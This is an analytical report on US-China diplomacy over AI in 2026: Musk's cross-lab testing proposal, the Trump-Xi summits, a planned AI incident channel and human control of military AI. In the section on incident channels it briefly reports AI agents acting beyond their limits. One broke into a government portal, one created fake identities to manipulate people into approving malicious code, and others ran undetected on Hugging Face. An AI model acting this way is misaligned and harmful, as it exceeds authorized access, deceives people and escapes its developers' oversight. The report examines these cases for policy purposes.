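Huang's position conflicts with Amodei's, but not necessarily with Musk's, since engineers normally test a product before they sell it. It is still an open question who does the testing. Nick Reese, a former technology policy director at the Department of Homeland Security, told Huamani and Chan that the AI industry could define success as airlines do, by being on time and not crashing. Airlines can do this partly because a government regulator must certify a new aircraft design before it carries passengers.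 Huang did not call for anything similar in his reported remarks. Musk said that Congress might eventually create an AI regulator, but he wanted to start without one.

Engineers can also certify a wing because they understand how wings fail. Pachocki's warning that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed suggests that AI developers do not yet have that understanding of their systems. If so, calling safety an engineering problem is a reason to spend more time on it.

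Huang has a commercial interest in the question because slower development could mean fewer chip sales. He also has access to the White House. ABC News reports that Trump has consulted him.

### Washington

Trump had rejected an AI slowdown before Musk presented his plan at the summit. On Sunday 13 September, at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, he told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins". He said "we can put guardrails" but blamed "negative forces" for bringing up things that would not happen (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). The next day, in a rapid series of social media posts, he called existential fears about AI "a hoax". He did not mention cross-lab testing in any of his reported remarks from those days.

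His main argument was that regulation would slow American labs down and let China overtake them. This is a serious objection to rules that bind only American companies, but a much weaker one to Musk's plan, because Chinese labs would wait the same week or two before a release. The administration would have better reason to object to giving Chinese labs access to unreleased American models. Musk proposed this less than a week after three US security agencies had accused Chinese labs of copying American models on an industrial scale.

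Trump had been more open to joint guardrails in the spring. After meeting Xi in Beijing in May, he said the two had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails", according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit*. US officials said at the time that talks were possible because America was ahead. By September Trump was citing that lead as a reason not to regulate.

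That lead was shrinking. China Daily's *US urged to collaborate more in the field of AI* (2026) cites an estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence that top Chinese models were 3 percent behind their American rivals on benchmark scores after a DeepSeek release in September. The gap had been about 9 percent in May and 15 percent earlier in the year. Benchmarks can understate the gap, because scores bunch together near the top of tests that models have almost solved. But the trend matters if Washington is willing to talk only while it is ahead.

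On 15 September Bessent said the United States needed to develop more open models to counter China's. This was industrial policy, not an answer to Musk, but it would let Chinese labs test more American models without permission, as American labs already can with Kimi. It would also increase the number of powerful models that nobody can recall once they are released.

The administration did want to discuss AI risks with China, but through government officials, who had almost no role in Musk's plan. It had hoped for at least one round of dedicated talks before Xi arrived on 24 September, according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*. Its priority was a working group of officials with technical expertise and the authority to negotiate. After many delays, AI ended up on the agenda of a meeting between Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, about trade and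 other issues.

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, had proposed the narrow antitrust exemption that went into the annual defense bill. Claims Journal reports that it would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract their data. The senators were thus treating Chinese labs as one of the threats that American labs should warn each other about, while Musk wanted to bring some of the same labs into the group.

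By the end of the month Trump was willing to accept voluntary measures. On 29 September the heads of major AI companies met him at the White House and signed an accord. China Daily describes it as calling for stronger internal controls and reviews of AI models. Going by that description, a company could comply without showing a model to a competitor.

### Beijing

At the Chinese foreign ministry on 14 September, a reporter said that Musk and others had called over the weekend for slower frontier development, and that they thought China's strength in AI could be a national security risk for the United States, according to 凤凰网. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered that AI affects the well-being of all humanity and that everyone should help make it open, inclusive and beneficial. He said that spreading "threat narratives", confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt global governance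 of AI. Although the question named Musk, Guo's statement was not a reply to him.

The site published this at 4:09 p.m. Beijing time, or 1:09 a.m. on Monday in Los Angeles. Musk had not yet given his talk, so Guo cannot have been responding to the proposal Musk made there. The view of China in the question was also much closer to Amodei's than to Musk's, and ABC News treats Guo's statement as criticism of Amodei's essay.

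The state-run Global Times attacked the essay, calling Amodei's remarks "packed with containment provisions targeting China" and a "Cold War playbook" for AI. The containment charge is partly fair, since Amodei wants to keep the chip restrictions. The "Cold War playbook" charge leaves out his call for cooperation with China, and his Cold War model was the treaties that capped both sides' missiles.

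Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, was friendlier. On 15 September he told the Xiangshan Forum, an annual security conference in Beijing, that the two countries should "go ahead and build up" dialogue on AI. He saw "a growing need" for cooperation and asked how they could "manage the balance". Because he is no longer ambassador, his remarks did not commit the Chinese government to anything.

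Xie Feng, China's current ambassador to the United States, told Newsweek on 29 September that the two countries should jointly install "guardrails and brakes" and avoid an arms race. He also said that open source does not create insecurity, and that the real danger comes from technological decoupling and isolation.

China Daily repeated these remarks on 6 October in an article about experts who wanted the United States to cooperate more. One of them, Sean Stein, president of the US-China Business Council, thought the two countries could have a meaningful conversation about AI security because both want to stop hackers from manipulating AI. Another, the head of a Pakistani research institute, praised China's approach as "win-win cooperation". Neither runs an AI lab, and China Daily called on only the United States to change.

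### Why Beijing wants cooperation but not on American terms

Beijing can welcome talks about shared dangers and still reject Amodei's offer, because that offer would help keep China behind. He wants both countries to slow down eventually, but he also wants Washington to keep restricting China's access to chips. A joint slowdown would keep American labs ahead, and Chinese labs would give up more by agreeing to it because they have been catching up.

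Altman's terms are easier for Beijing to accept in principle, because he wants both countries to share in the oversight and neither to gain a decisive lead in the technology. But OpenAI has also said that protecting the American lead is a matter of national security. A Chinese official could reasonably ask which position would guide the company once a deal took effect.

China's terms are talks between equals, open technology and a global organization that any country can join. Xie calls decoupling the real source of risk, which is in effect a safety argument against export controls. He defends open source but does not address the problem of recalling a dangerous model. Ten days after the China Daily article, Beijing proposed its own new limits on AI exports, so it objects less to export controls in general than to controls aimed at China.

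Beijing also gives up very little by supporting cooperation in general terms. That support makes the United States look like the obstacle, and none of these officials offered to let foreigners examine a Chinese lab.

Musk's plan includes fewer of the things Beijing has objected to. It has no chip restrictions or speed limit, and American and Chinese labs would test each other's models. But it bypasses the Chinese government, leaves out most of the world, and would let an American company announce that a Chinese model is unsafe. Chinese labs would be unlikely to join without official approval, especially since officials had discussed in July limiting foreign access to unreleased models. The Chinese government does not appear to have said whether it would approve.

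## Why did experts expect no sweeping AI deal between Trump and Xi?

By mid-September, Chinese officials and American AI executives had spoken in favor of cooperation. But on 15 September, ahead of Trump and Xi's meeting on the 24th, Ruberry reported in Semafor that "experts" thought a sweeping AI deal unlikely.

The summary and opening lines of that report don't name the experts. They link to CNBC and Fortune, but only for the remarks by Musk and Altman. The report came from Flagship, a daily newsletter in which Semafor largely condenses other outlets' reporting, so the experts had probably spoken to other journalists. Semafor had published a similar forecast before Trump's trip to Beijing in May. *AI tensions loom over Trump-Xi meeting* cites unnamed analysts who doubted that Beijing would accept significant guardrails, alongside reporting by The New York Times and Reuters.

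Several specialists made much the same forecast under their own names, mostly a few days after Semafor, and they gave reasons.

### What would count as a deal?

An "AI deal" could be any of three very different things:

| Kind of agreement | What the governments commit to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sweeping deal | Limits on how their labs develop or release models, with some way to check | The rules and inspections that Altman wanted |
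| Narrow agreement | A rule or shared statement about one danger | The 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons |
| Channel for talks | Meetings or an emergency line, with no promises about conduct | The Geneva talks of May 2024 |

Each kind of agreement had supporters. *Tech insiders are building bunkers*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, asked for a strong international agreement to end the "reckless competition" in AI. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official quoted by MacCarthy and Schonander, wanted agreements that would constrain China's AI development and put "modest constraints" on American AI too. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology, hoped for a crisis mechanism with red lines on issues such as cyberattacks and the theft of models. MacCarthy and Schonander thought even Triolo's proposal was too ambitious for the next round of talks.

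Experts differed on how much cooperation to rule out. In *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal* (2026), Campbell calls a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but sees a possible opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), published the day before Semafor's report, also cautions in its full title against counting the two leaders out.

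Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), fellows of the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, were gloomier in *AI Safety*. One of them, Kevin Allison, expected at best "a working group, hotline, or framework for future talks". Goddard (2026), in *Don’t Expect an AI Deal from Trump-Xi Summit*, quotes a former Trump administration official who told Politico, "There isn't a deal to be had on AI", and doubted that there ever would be. One summit can't settle whether there will ever be a deal, and because the official is unnamed, readers can't tell whether he or she knew anything about the negotiations.

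Musk's plan falls between a narrow agreement and a sweeping deal. It would not limit anyone's AI development, but both governments would have to allow their labs to open unreleased models to foreign rivals for as long as the testing continued. Officials could discuss the plan through a channel for talks, but setting up a channel would not secure that permission.

### Each side suspects a trap

The United States and China "each see the other as the problem", according to an ABC News headline. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) quotes Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, as saying that the Chinese naturally regard any American proposal for limits on a technology "as being a trap".

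Some Americans have the same suspicion about China. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a defense think tank in Virginia, argues that China knows it is behind in AI models and the hardware to run them, so it would gain by slowing everyone else down while it tried to speed up.

Beijing fears that a joint slowdown would keep China behind even if both countries obeyed it, while the institute fears that only the United States would obey. A reliable way to detect cheating would therefore reassure Washington but not Beijing.

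The two governments also disagree about what makes AI dangerous. Allison thinks Beijing cares most about protecting the Communist Party, so it may regard a chatbot that criticizes the party as a safety failure. But this disagreement matters much less for an agreement about one specific danger. Emily Otto, another of the fellows, sees common ground on control, since neither country wants an AI system to cause a catastrophe by following imprecise instructions.

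Some influential people in China share this concern. Xue Lan, who advises the Chinese government, said at an event in Washington in April that "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe". According to *MAD problem*, Xue and Yi Zeng, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing, called for global efforts to regulate AI and even slow it down. The disagreement about risk is therefore a good reason to doubt a sweeping deal, but a weaker reason to doubt a narrow one.

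### Trump wanted to win the race

Trump had repeatedly said that whoever leads in AI "wins". If he believes this, he has little reason to accept equal limits while the US is ahead. *MAD problem* describes a similar belief among some American technologists that the first country to build a self-improving model could gain an enormous strategic advantage. Chinese experts tend to see AI as a source of economic growth, "more nuclear power than nuclear weapon". That may make China less desperate to be first, but it also makes a slowdown look like a threat to growth.

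Trump's policy was less consistent than his slogans. In December 2025 he signaled that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China, which shocked many people, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*. Chinese restrictions on buying the chips then delayed deliveries. Trump was willing to allow advanced chip sales to a rival, so he might also have bargained over AI safety if China had offered enough in return.

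A deal could also have helped Trump at home. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a poll in which 63% of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity". But Xi had little reason to make concessions. On the day of the summit, Semafor (2026) reported that many observers thought Xi had more leverage because Trump's ratings were falling before the November midterm elections.

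### Compliance is hard to verify

Arms control usually works by counting weapons. During the Cold War, each side could photograph the other's missile silos from space, so a treaty could cap their number. The National Institute for Public Policy argues that AI doesn't fit this "count-and-cap" approach because it is a general-purpose technology and countries compete over inputs such as chips, factories and talent.

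The institute accuses both governments of overlooking this in their July 2025 AI plans. That seems unfair to the American plan, *Winning the Race*, which encouraged companies to publish open models. But the argument about verification is sound, because satellite images can show a large data center but not whether the chips inside are training a dangerous model or serving customers.

A treaty might limit the chips and data centers on the institute's own list, since those can still be counted. Some promises are also much easier to check than others. If a lab broke a promise not to publish a model's weights, everyone would notice, but checking that it hadn't trained the model in secret would require inspectors. Most of the sweeping proposals, including any ban on self-improving AI, depend on promises that would need inspectors.

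Earlier promises had also held up badly. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets. Elly Rostoum, another of the fellows, says the deal has almost no force left, if it ever had any. CSIS reports strong evidence since 2023 that Chinese state hackers have entered American energy, water and communications networks, though the 2015 deal did not cover such intrusions. When reporters asked Trump in May whether he had raised hacking with Xi, he said, "what they do, we do too". It is hard to imagine either government trusting the other's word about what happens inside its AI labs.

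### Taiwan, trade and Iran

James Lewis, also one of the fellows, called the September meeting a summit of "Taiwan, technology, and trade". Several of these issues had deadlines. ChinaFile's *What to Watch at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) explains that a truce of October 2025 was due to last only one year. It had suspended new American export rules and Chinese controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Trump had also delayed a proposed $14 billion arms sale to Taiwan that Beijing wanted him to stop.

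The war with Iran, which had begun in February, was also urgent for both leaders, since China depends on energy from the region. Just Security's *Early Edition* (2026) for 10 September reported that American forces had sunk five of Iran's tankers, and that Iran said it had then attacked ten ships near the Strait of Hormuz.

The crowded agenda is a weaker explanation than the others. The bigger problem was that officials had no agreement ready to sign. Leaders usually approve what their officials have already negotiated, and they can sign a finished AI agreement in minutes, however many other subjects they discuss. The Atlantic Council even thought that fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda.

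### Too little time to prepare

On 17 September, a week before the summit, ChinaFile reported that the two governments had still not settled when they would hold their planned AI dialogue, who would take part or what they would discuss. The next day, Hashim and colleagues wrote that Bessent and He Lifeng would hold talks that Sunday, four days before the leaders met. By comparison, the first US-Soviet treaty to limit nuclear missiles took about two and a half years to negotiate.

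Outside experts had begun to outline ways of pacing AI development, after significant earlier work on possible methods, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. But the think tank warns that key groups may not engage with the idea until at least one of the two governments calls it a priority or a possibility. Trump had just rejected a slowdown, so Washington was unlikely to do so.

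The governments were partly responsible for the shortage of time, since Trump and Xi had agreed to hold AI talks four months earlier, in May. The shortage is therefore strong evidence for the forecast, because governments that badly wanted a sweeping deal would have started work on it in the summer.

### Would it be enough to admit the danger?

Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told the Associated Press that a formal agreement might be "near impossible" but that the two leaders didn't need one. She said in the ABC News report that they "just need to create political space by acknowledging AI poses risks to both countries".

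Political space matters because anyone who works with the other side can be accused of helping a rival. An American lab that gave DeepSeek a test for deception, for example, might have to defend itself before Congress. If Trump had said publicly that AI endangered both Americans and Chinese, the lab could cite him in its defense. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) wants the US government to work closely with frontier developers on safety talks, so that officials don't accidentally reveal trade secrets or national security information. Labs would help more willingly if the president had endorsed the talks.

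Even acknowledging the risk could be difficult for Trump, who had called existential fears about AI a hoax ten days before the summit. Acknowledging it might not be enough either. Trump said in May that he and Xi had discussed guardrails, but the official talks that were supposed to follow had not begun by September. Sacks may be right that cooperation needs political support from the top, but it also needs someone to organize the meetings.

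The analysts quoted by CBS News on 16 September demanded more, warning that the two countries had to get over their mutual distrust before it was too late. Their warning about the race is reasonable, but their demand is very hard to meet because both governments have had good reasons to distrust each other for decades. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing is more practical, arguing in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that cooperation should exist alongside competition. The history of official talks gives this view some support.

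### Geneva, May 2024

The talks go back to November 2023, when Biden and Xi agreed in San Francisco to open a channel for consultations on AI. Three months later, Axios' *What U.S.–China cooperation on AI could look like* (2024) cited analysts who said the two countries couldn't agree on what problems they were trying to solve.

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander blame the disappointing result on who attended. The United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The conversation drifted from AI risks to politics and trade.

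*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* reports, based on accounts from four people who attended, that the Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic. They quickly turned to export controls, which they saw as another attempt to hold China back.

If the problem was that the wrong people attended, both governments could fix it by sending engineers next time. But engineers would have made little difference if China cared mainly about chips, because the Americans had not come to negotiate about them. The chip explanation seems more convincing, since a government that takes runaway AI seriously would probably have sent someone who understood it. There was no second round, and Xiao wrote on 3 September 2026 that Geneva was still the last official AI dialogue between the two countries.

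### The nuclear statement, November 2024

Six months after Geneva, Biden and Xi met in Peru and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The agreement was narrow, and the two governments reached it without a successful dialogue on AI.

Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years* calls the statement terse but striking. Strategists had worried that rival powers would give unreliable AI systems full or nearly full control over nuclear launches. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither government made its promise conditional on the other's. Each had its own reasons to keep humans in charge, so they only had to negotiate when and how to say so.

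This is why distrust didn't prevent the statement. Neither side had to give anything up or check whether the other was complying. A pledge not to let AI help terrorists build biological weapons could work the same way, but a limit on training frontier models could not, because each country would want to break it if the other did. The statement led to nothing further on AI. Biden left office two months later, and the official dialogue did not resume.

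### Beijing, May 2026

AI returned to the agenda largely because of Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model that had found unknown flaws in software in April. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Chinese officials first suspected American hype or a pretext for denying China access. They then worried that American companies would have powerful hacking tools while Chinese networks remained exposed. Lee thinks this gave China a real incentive to agree on rules about misuse and crisis communication. In Geneva, by contrast, Chinese officials had treated such dangers as theoretical.

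The US Treasury prepared the trip. Its officials announced beforehand that Trump and Xi would discuss AI security and "threats from nonstate actors", such as criminals and terrorists, according to Hass and Chan's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI*. Experts quoted in The Standard's *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks* wanted the leaders to discuss steps such as a hotline for an AI crisis.

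The two governments described the result differently. Bessent said the countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep AI models away from nonstate actors. On 19 May, Guo Jiakun of the Chinese foreign ministry said the leaders had agreed on a dialogue between the two governments. According to CSIS, China gave no date for the dialogue, and the United States had issued no similar statement by the following week.

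The White House fact sheet did not mention AI. According to Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*, the fact sheet covered aircraft and farm sales, Iran and North Korea, and called two new boards for trade and investment the "cornerstone" of the agreement. Liu thinks the trade board is meant for goods that are not sensitive, which leaves AI and advanced chips "outside the room". The omission suggests that AI talks mattered less to Trump than the sales did, though it doesn't prove that the White House opposed the talks, since Bessent had promoted them.

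Over the summer, nobody settled what the dialogue would cover. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thought the topics might be broader than in 2024 and suggested discussing AI's effects on youth employment, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Beijing Says China, US Should Work Together to Promote AI Governance*. Youth employment would be easier to discuss than runaway agents, but discussing it would do nothing to prevent them. Sun also wanted to leave chip exports to separate meetings, as MacCarthy and Schonander did. It was promising that a Chinese scholar would set aside the subject that had derailed the Geneva talks.

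MacCarthy and Schonander mentioned a rumor that China might send Cai Qi, one of the Communist Party's most senior leaders. They worried that his presence could make the first meeting political, as in Geneva, unless both sides also brought technical experts. By early September, that meeting had still not taken place.

Three years of official contact had produced one unsuccessful meeting, one statement about nuclear weapons and a promise of more talks, so it was easy to predict that a single day in Washington would not produce a sweeping deal. Smaller outcomes were harder to predict. Campbell saw a chance of cooperation on specific dangers, while Allison expected a channel for talks at best.

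## What did Trump and Xi agree on AI?

In Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a line of communication for AI incidents. After the two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump and Bessent said they had also agreed on "minimum guardrails" and on human involvement in military decisions. China's published account of the meeting mentions neither. As the experts had forecast, the two leaders set no limits on what AI labs may build or release.

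### The summit in Washington

The September agreement grew out of the trade talks that Bessent and He Lifeng held the weekend before. The Americans proposed an alert system there for AI incidents that threaten national security, as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. China's commerce ministry called this part of the talks the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

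Adding AI to the trade talks had a practical advantage because Bessent and He already met regularly and had the authority to negotiate. It also made it easier for either side to bargain over safety and chips together, and export controls had already derailed the Geneva talks in 2024.

Trump lowered expectations on the morning of the summit, 24 September, when he said that "super intelligence" would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that China took the same position. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes the remark from Bloomberg.

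Xi sounded more interested in safeguards. He told Trump that the two sides could "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) contrasts Xi's call for safeguards with Trump's resistance to curbs. But in the quoted remark, Xi proposes only more dialogue and a joint effort against misuse, not limits on either country's labs, so Trump may have been roughly right about China's position.

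### Two versions of the agreement

The White House published its version of the agreement late on Friday 25 September in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China published its own on Saturday in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). AI is seventh of the eight items on the Chinese list. The table compares the Chinese wording with the White House wording quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

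| | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |
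| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | No mention of a new name |

The two versions are so similar that officials probably negotiated the wording. That was an improvement on May, when only China announced a dialogue and the White House fact sheet didn't mention AI.

Both governments wrote of the "next" exchange, so they seem to have counted the weekend's talks as the first. An October meeting would have fit the American wording but not the Chinese. The South Korean news agency Yonhap, which wrote the Korea Times report, thought the phrase referred to Trump and Xi's own meeting in Shenzhen. If so, the governments could keep their promise without sending any AI specialists.

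Trump introduced the term "super intelligence" and wants all US documents to use it because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake". The administration uses the term for any AI, so it is easy to confuse with what researchers call superintelligence. An "SI incident" could therefore involve an ordinary model. China has not adopted the term in its own statements. After the Shenzhen meeting, Xinhua used "super intelligence" when reporting Trump's words and "artificial intelligence" when reporting Xi's.

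The Chinese list ends with a separate promise that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Neither government has explained how the memorandum would relate to the incident channel. The two could overlap if a runaway AI agent broke into a military network, since the victim might mistake the intrusion for an attack by the other country's forces.

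### Did the September agreement matter?

Two senior Americans quickly set limits on the agreement. One was Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. He warned that the talks should not lead to international rules, writing on X that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He also rejected any "globalist scheme of control" for AI.

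On 29 September, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because that would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese competitors, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*, a Reuters report. He wanted to keep the American lead, though he added that the United States already worked with Xi's government "in so many ways". The White House had announced the dialogue four days earlier. The two positions are compatible only if the dialogue is for exchanging information and not for writing joint rules.

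Beijing was more positive. It called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. Analysts still considered its steps toward cooperation important because they created working groups that could keep disputes from escalating. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) sees the agreement as acknowledging that the two countries are serious competitors in AI.

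The analysts' point is reasonable, since the two governments had gone more than two years without a second round of official AI talks. But for AI, the benefit depends mostly on the incident channel, because talks every few months can't stop a crisis that develops in a day.

### What would an incident channel need?

Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. That hotline, which began in 1963 as a teletype link, let the two leaders reach each other quickly in a nuclear crisis. AI incidents are harder to deal with because they usually start inside a private company and officials may not recognize them.

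A closer model is the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. Governments wrote it after the Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl explosion for two days, until Swedish instruments detected the radiation. The convention defines which accidents count, requires each country to name a point of contact and to notify affected countries "forthwith", and allows governments to share information in confidence. The United States and China are both parties to it, so they have already accepted these four elements for another dangerous technology.

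Two recent cases, both described in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, show why it is difficult to define an incident. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal without permission. In August it became public that an Anthropic model had created fake identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code. If an incident means damage in the other country, Washington would not have had to tell Beijing about either case. If it means that a developer lost control of a model, both cases and the attack on Hugging Face would probably count.

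The threshold in the American proposal, a threat to national security, would exclude most minor failures. But it might also exclude near misses, which are often the most useful to other labs because there is still time to fix the fault before anyone is hurt.

The two governments would also need to decide whether deliberate misuse counts. If criminals used a Chinese open-weight model to attack an American power company, for example, the developer would not have lost control of anything on its own servers, but the US government would still want China's help.

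Each government needs to name an office that is staffed at all hours by people who understand technical reports. It isn't obvious which American agency should take the calls, since Bessent's Treasury negotiated the channel, CAISI tests models and CISA protects civilian networks. The agreed contact also has to be willing to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

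A first warning would have to arrive within hours, but it could be very short. For example, the US could tell China that an American company has lost control of some agents, that the government didn't order the attack, and which addresses to block. A full explanation could take weeks. The two governments would also have to get the information from their labs in time. A 2025 California law gives large developers 15 days in most cases to report a serious incident to the state, which would be much too slow for a first warning. By Musk's account, OpenAI took a week to notice what its agents were doing on Hugging Face.

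An honest report may reveal an unfixed security flaw. The receiving government could use the flaw for spying, or cite the report as a reason to ban the other country's models. Without some assurance against both, the reporting country will report late and leave out the useful parts. China already restricts what people may tell foreigners about undisclosed software flaws, so its labs would need to know whether reports through the channel are exempt.

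Even with all this in place, a government could pass off a deliberate attack as the work of a runaway agent. The other side could ask for the agent's logs, but logs can be faked, and real ones might contain commercial secrets. A channel would work best for incidents in which both sides quickly see evidence of an accident, such as an agent that attacks targets in several countries at once, including the country it came from.

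Neither government appears to have published any of these details. Stan notes that the fact sheet doesn't define an incident, and Berkowitz says it is unclear what each side would tell the other. Some secrecy is normal for crisis communications, and the contacts may exist without a public announcement. But a lab can't prepare to report incidents without knowing which ones count.

### Who said "minimum guardrails"?

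Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the annual summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding, a brief hug and upbeat remarks. But Washington had tightened its chip rules three days earlier, and Jensen Huang had abruptly resigned as head of Nvidia over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy.

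BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC that he and Xi both had a strong interest in the subject and thought it "good to have at least minimum guardrails". He also said that they "didn't get into the definition" of "minimum". The article attributes the phrase "minimum guardrails" to Trump alone, though its headline suggests that the two leaders adopted it together. The exact words may have shifted in translation, since BigGo converts its dollar figures into yen and seems to have worked from a Japanese report.

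Trump gave Fox News a similar account the same day. He said both leaders backed safety regulations and would work on reasonable rules, according to News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026), which relays a Reuters report.

According to China's account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The account does not include the phrase "minimum guardrails". Trump called for more cooperation in areas such as "farm products, energy and super intelligence", according to the copy of the Chinese account that Xiong (2026) published under the same title.

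Trump used the phrase to describe an attitude he thought he and Xi shared. Xi's remarks are compatible with that description, but nobody has defined the guardrail, so it doesn't require anyone to do anything.

Trump's remarks were still a change from September, when he refused to work with Xi on governing AI. Public opinion may have contributed. KSL cites a September Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 55% of respondents said it would be good to slow AI development. Republicans then lost ground in the November midterms. When a reporter asked about working with Democrats on AI, Trump said he would not veto reasonable safeguards.

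The change had limits. Shortly before he met Xi, Trump told the APEC gathering that the United States opposed "globalist regulation" of AI, but that AI's harmful aspects needed careful management. A bilateral understanding with Xi would fit that position better than the kind of treaty Beijing has usually asked for, one open to all countries.

### Humans and military AI

On 20 November, after returning from Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC about a more specific agreement. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He also said AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that he called the agreement one of the major achievements of Trump's trip.

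The first statement covers every military decision, including a ship's automatic defenses firing at an incoming missile, while the second covers only major actions and leaves both militaries free to automate everything else. Later in the interview, Bessent said again that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved, so he probably meant the narrower rule.

The Chinese account of the meeting does not mention military AI. Xi's call for human control could include weapons, but he expressed it as something the two countries should do, and Xinhua does not report an agreement on it. The account also leaves out Iran and the Strait of Hormuz, which Trump raised in his opening remarks, so the omission of military AI is only weak evidence that Bessent was wrong. Still, only the American side has vouched for the agreement.

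The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons was much clearer, because it covered a single decision and both governments announced it. Bessent's version would extend the idea to conventional war, where it matters more in practice because armies already use AI to find targets and control drones. But it is also vaguer, since an officer who approves a list of 50 targets in a minute is "involved" even though the software has made most of the decision.

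*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side had explained by 28 November how the rule would work. Either country would struggle to check whether the other obeyed it, because an autonomous drone looks the same from outside as one with a human operator. But as with the nuclear statement, both governments have their own reasons to comply, so the agreement may hold without inspections.

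Bessent said that American labs needed to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks. He did not treat the agreement as a step toward wider cooperation.

### Bessent's idea of comparing tests

The official idea closest to Musk's came in a speech Bessent gave nine days before the Shenzhen meeting, at a New York dinner for the 60th anniversary of the National Committee on United States-China Relations. 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026) reports that he planned to make AI a main subject of consultations with the Chinese in Shenzhen. He hoped the two countries would exchange standards for testing large models and build a channel for notifying each other of risks. The site dates the dinner 11 November but published its report at about 4 a.m. New York time that day, so Bessent must have spoken on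 the evening of the 10th.

In such an exchange, CAISI might first show Chinese testers how it tests whether a model can break into a computer network. The Chinese testers could then run the same test on a new Kimi or Qwen model. Each side would learn how the other measures danger, and passing a test would mean roughly the same thing in both countries.

Exchanging tests instead of models would avoid distillation but leave each country judging its own models. The two governments could reduce that problem by publishing results for open-weight models, which either side can download and retest. It would be easiest to start with tests for deception.

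No reported account of the Shenzhen meeting suggests that the leaders adopted the idea. Bessent's reported remarks afterwards covered military AI, chips and trade, but not testing standards.

### Has any of this started?

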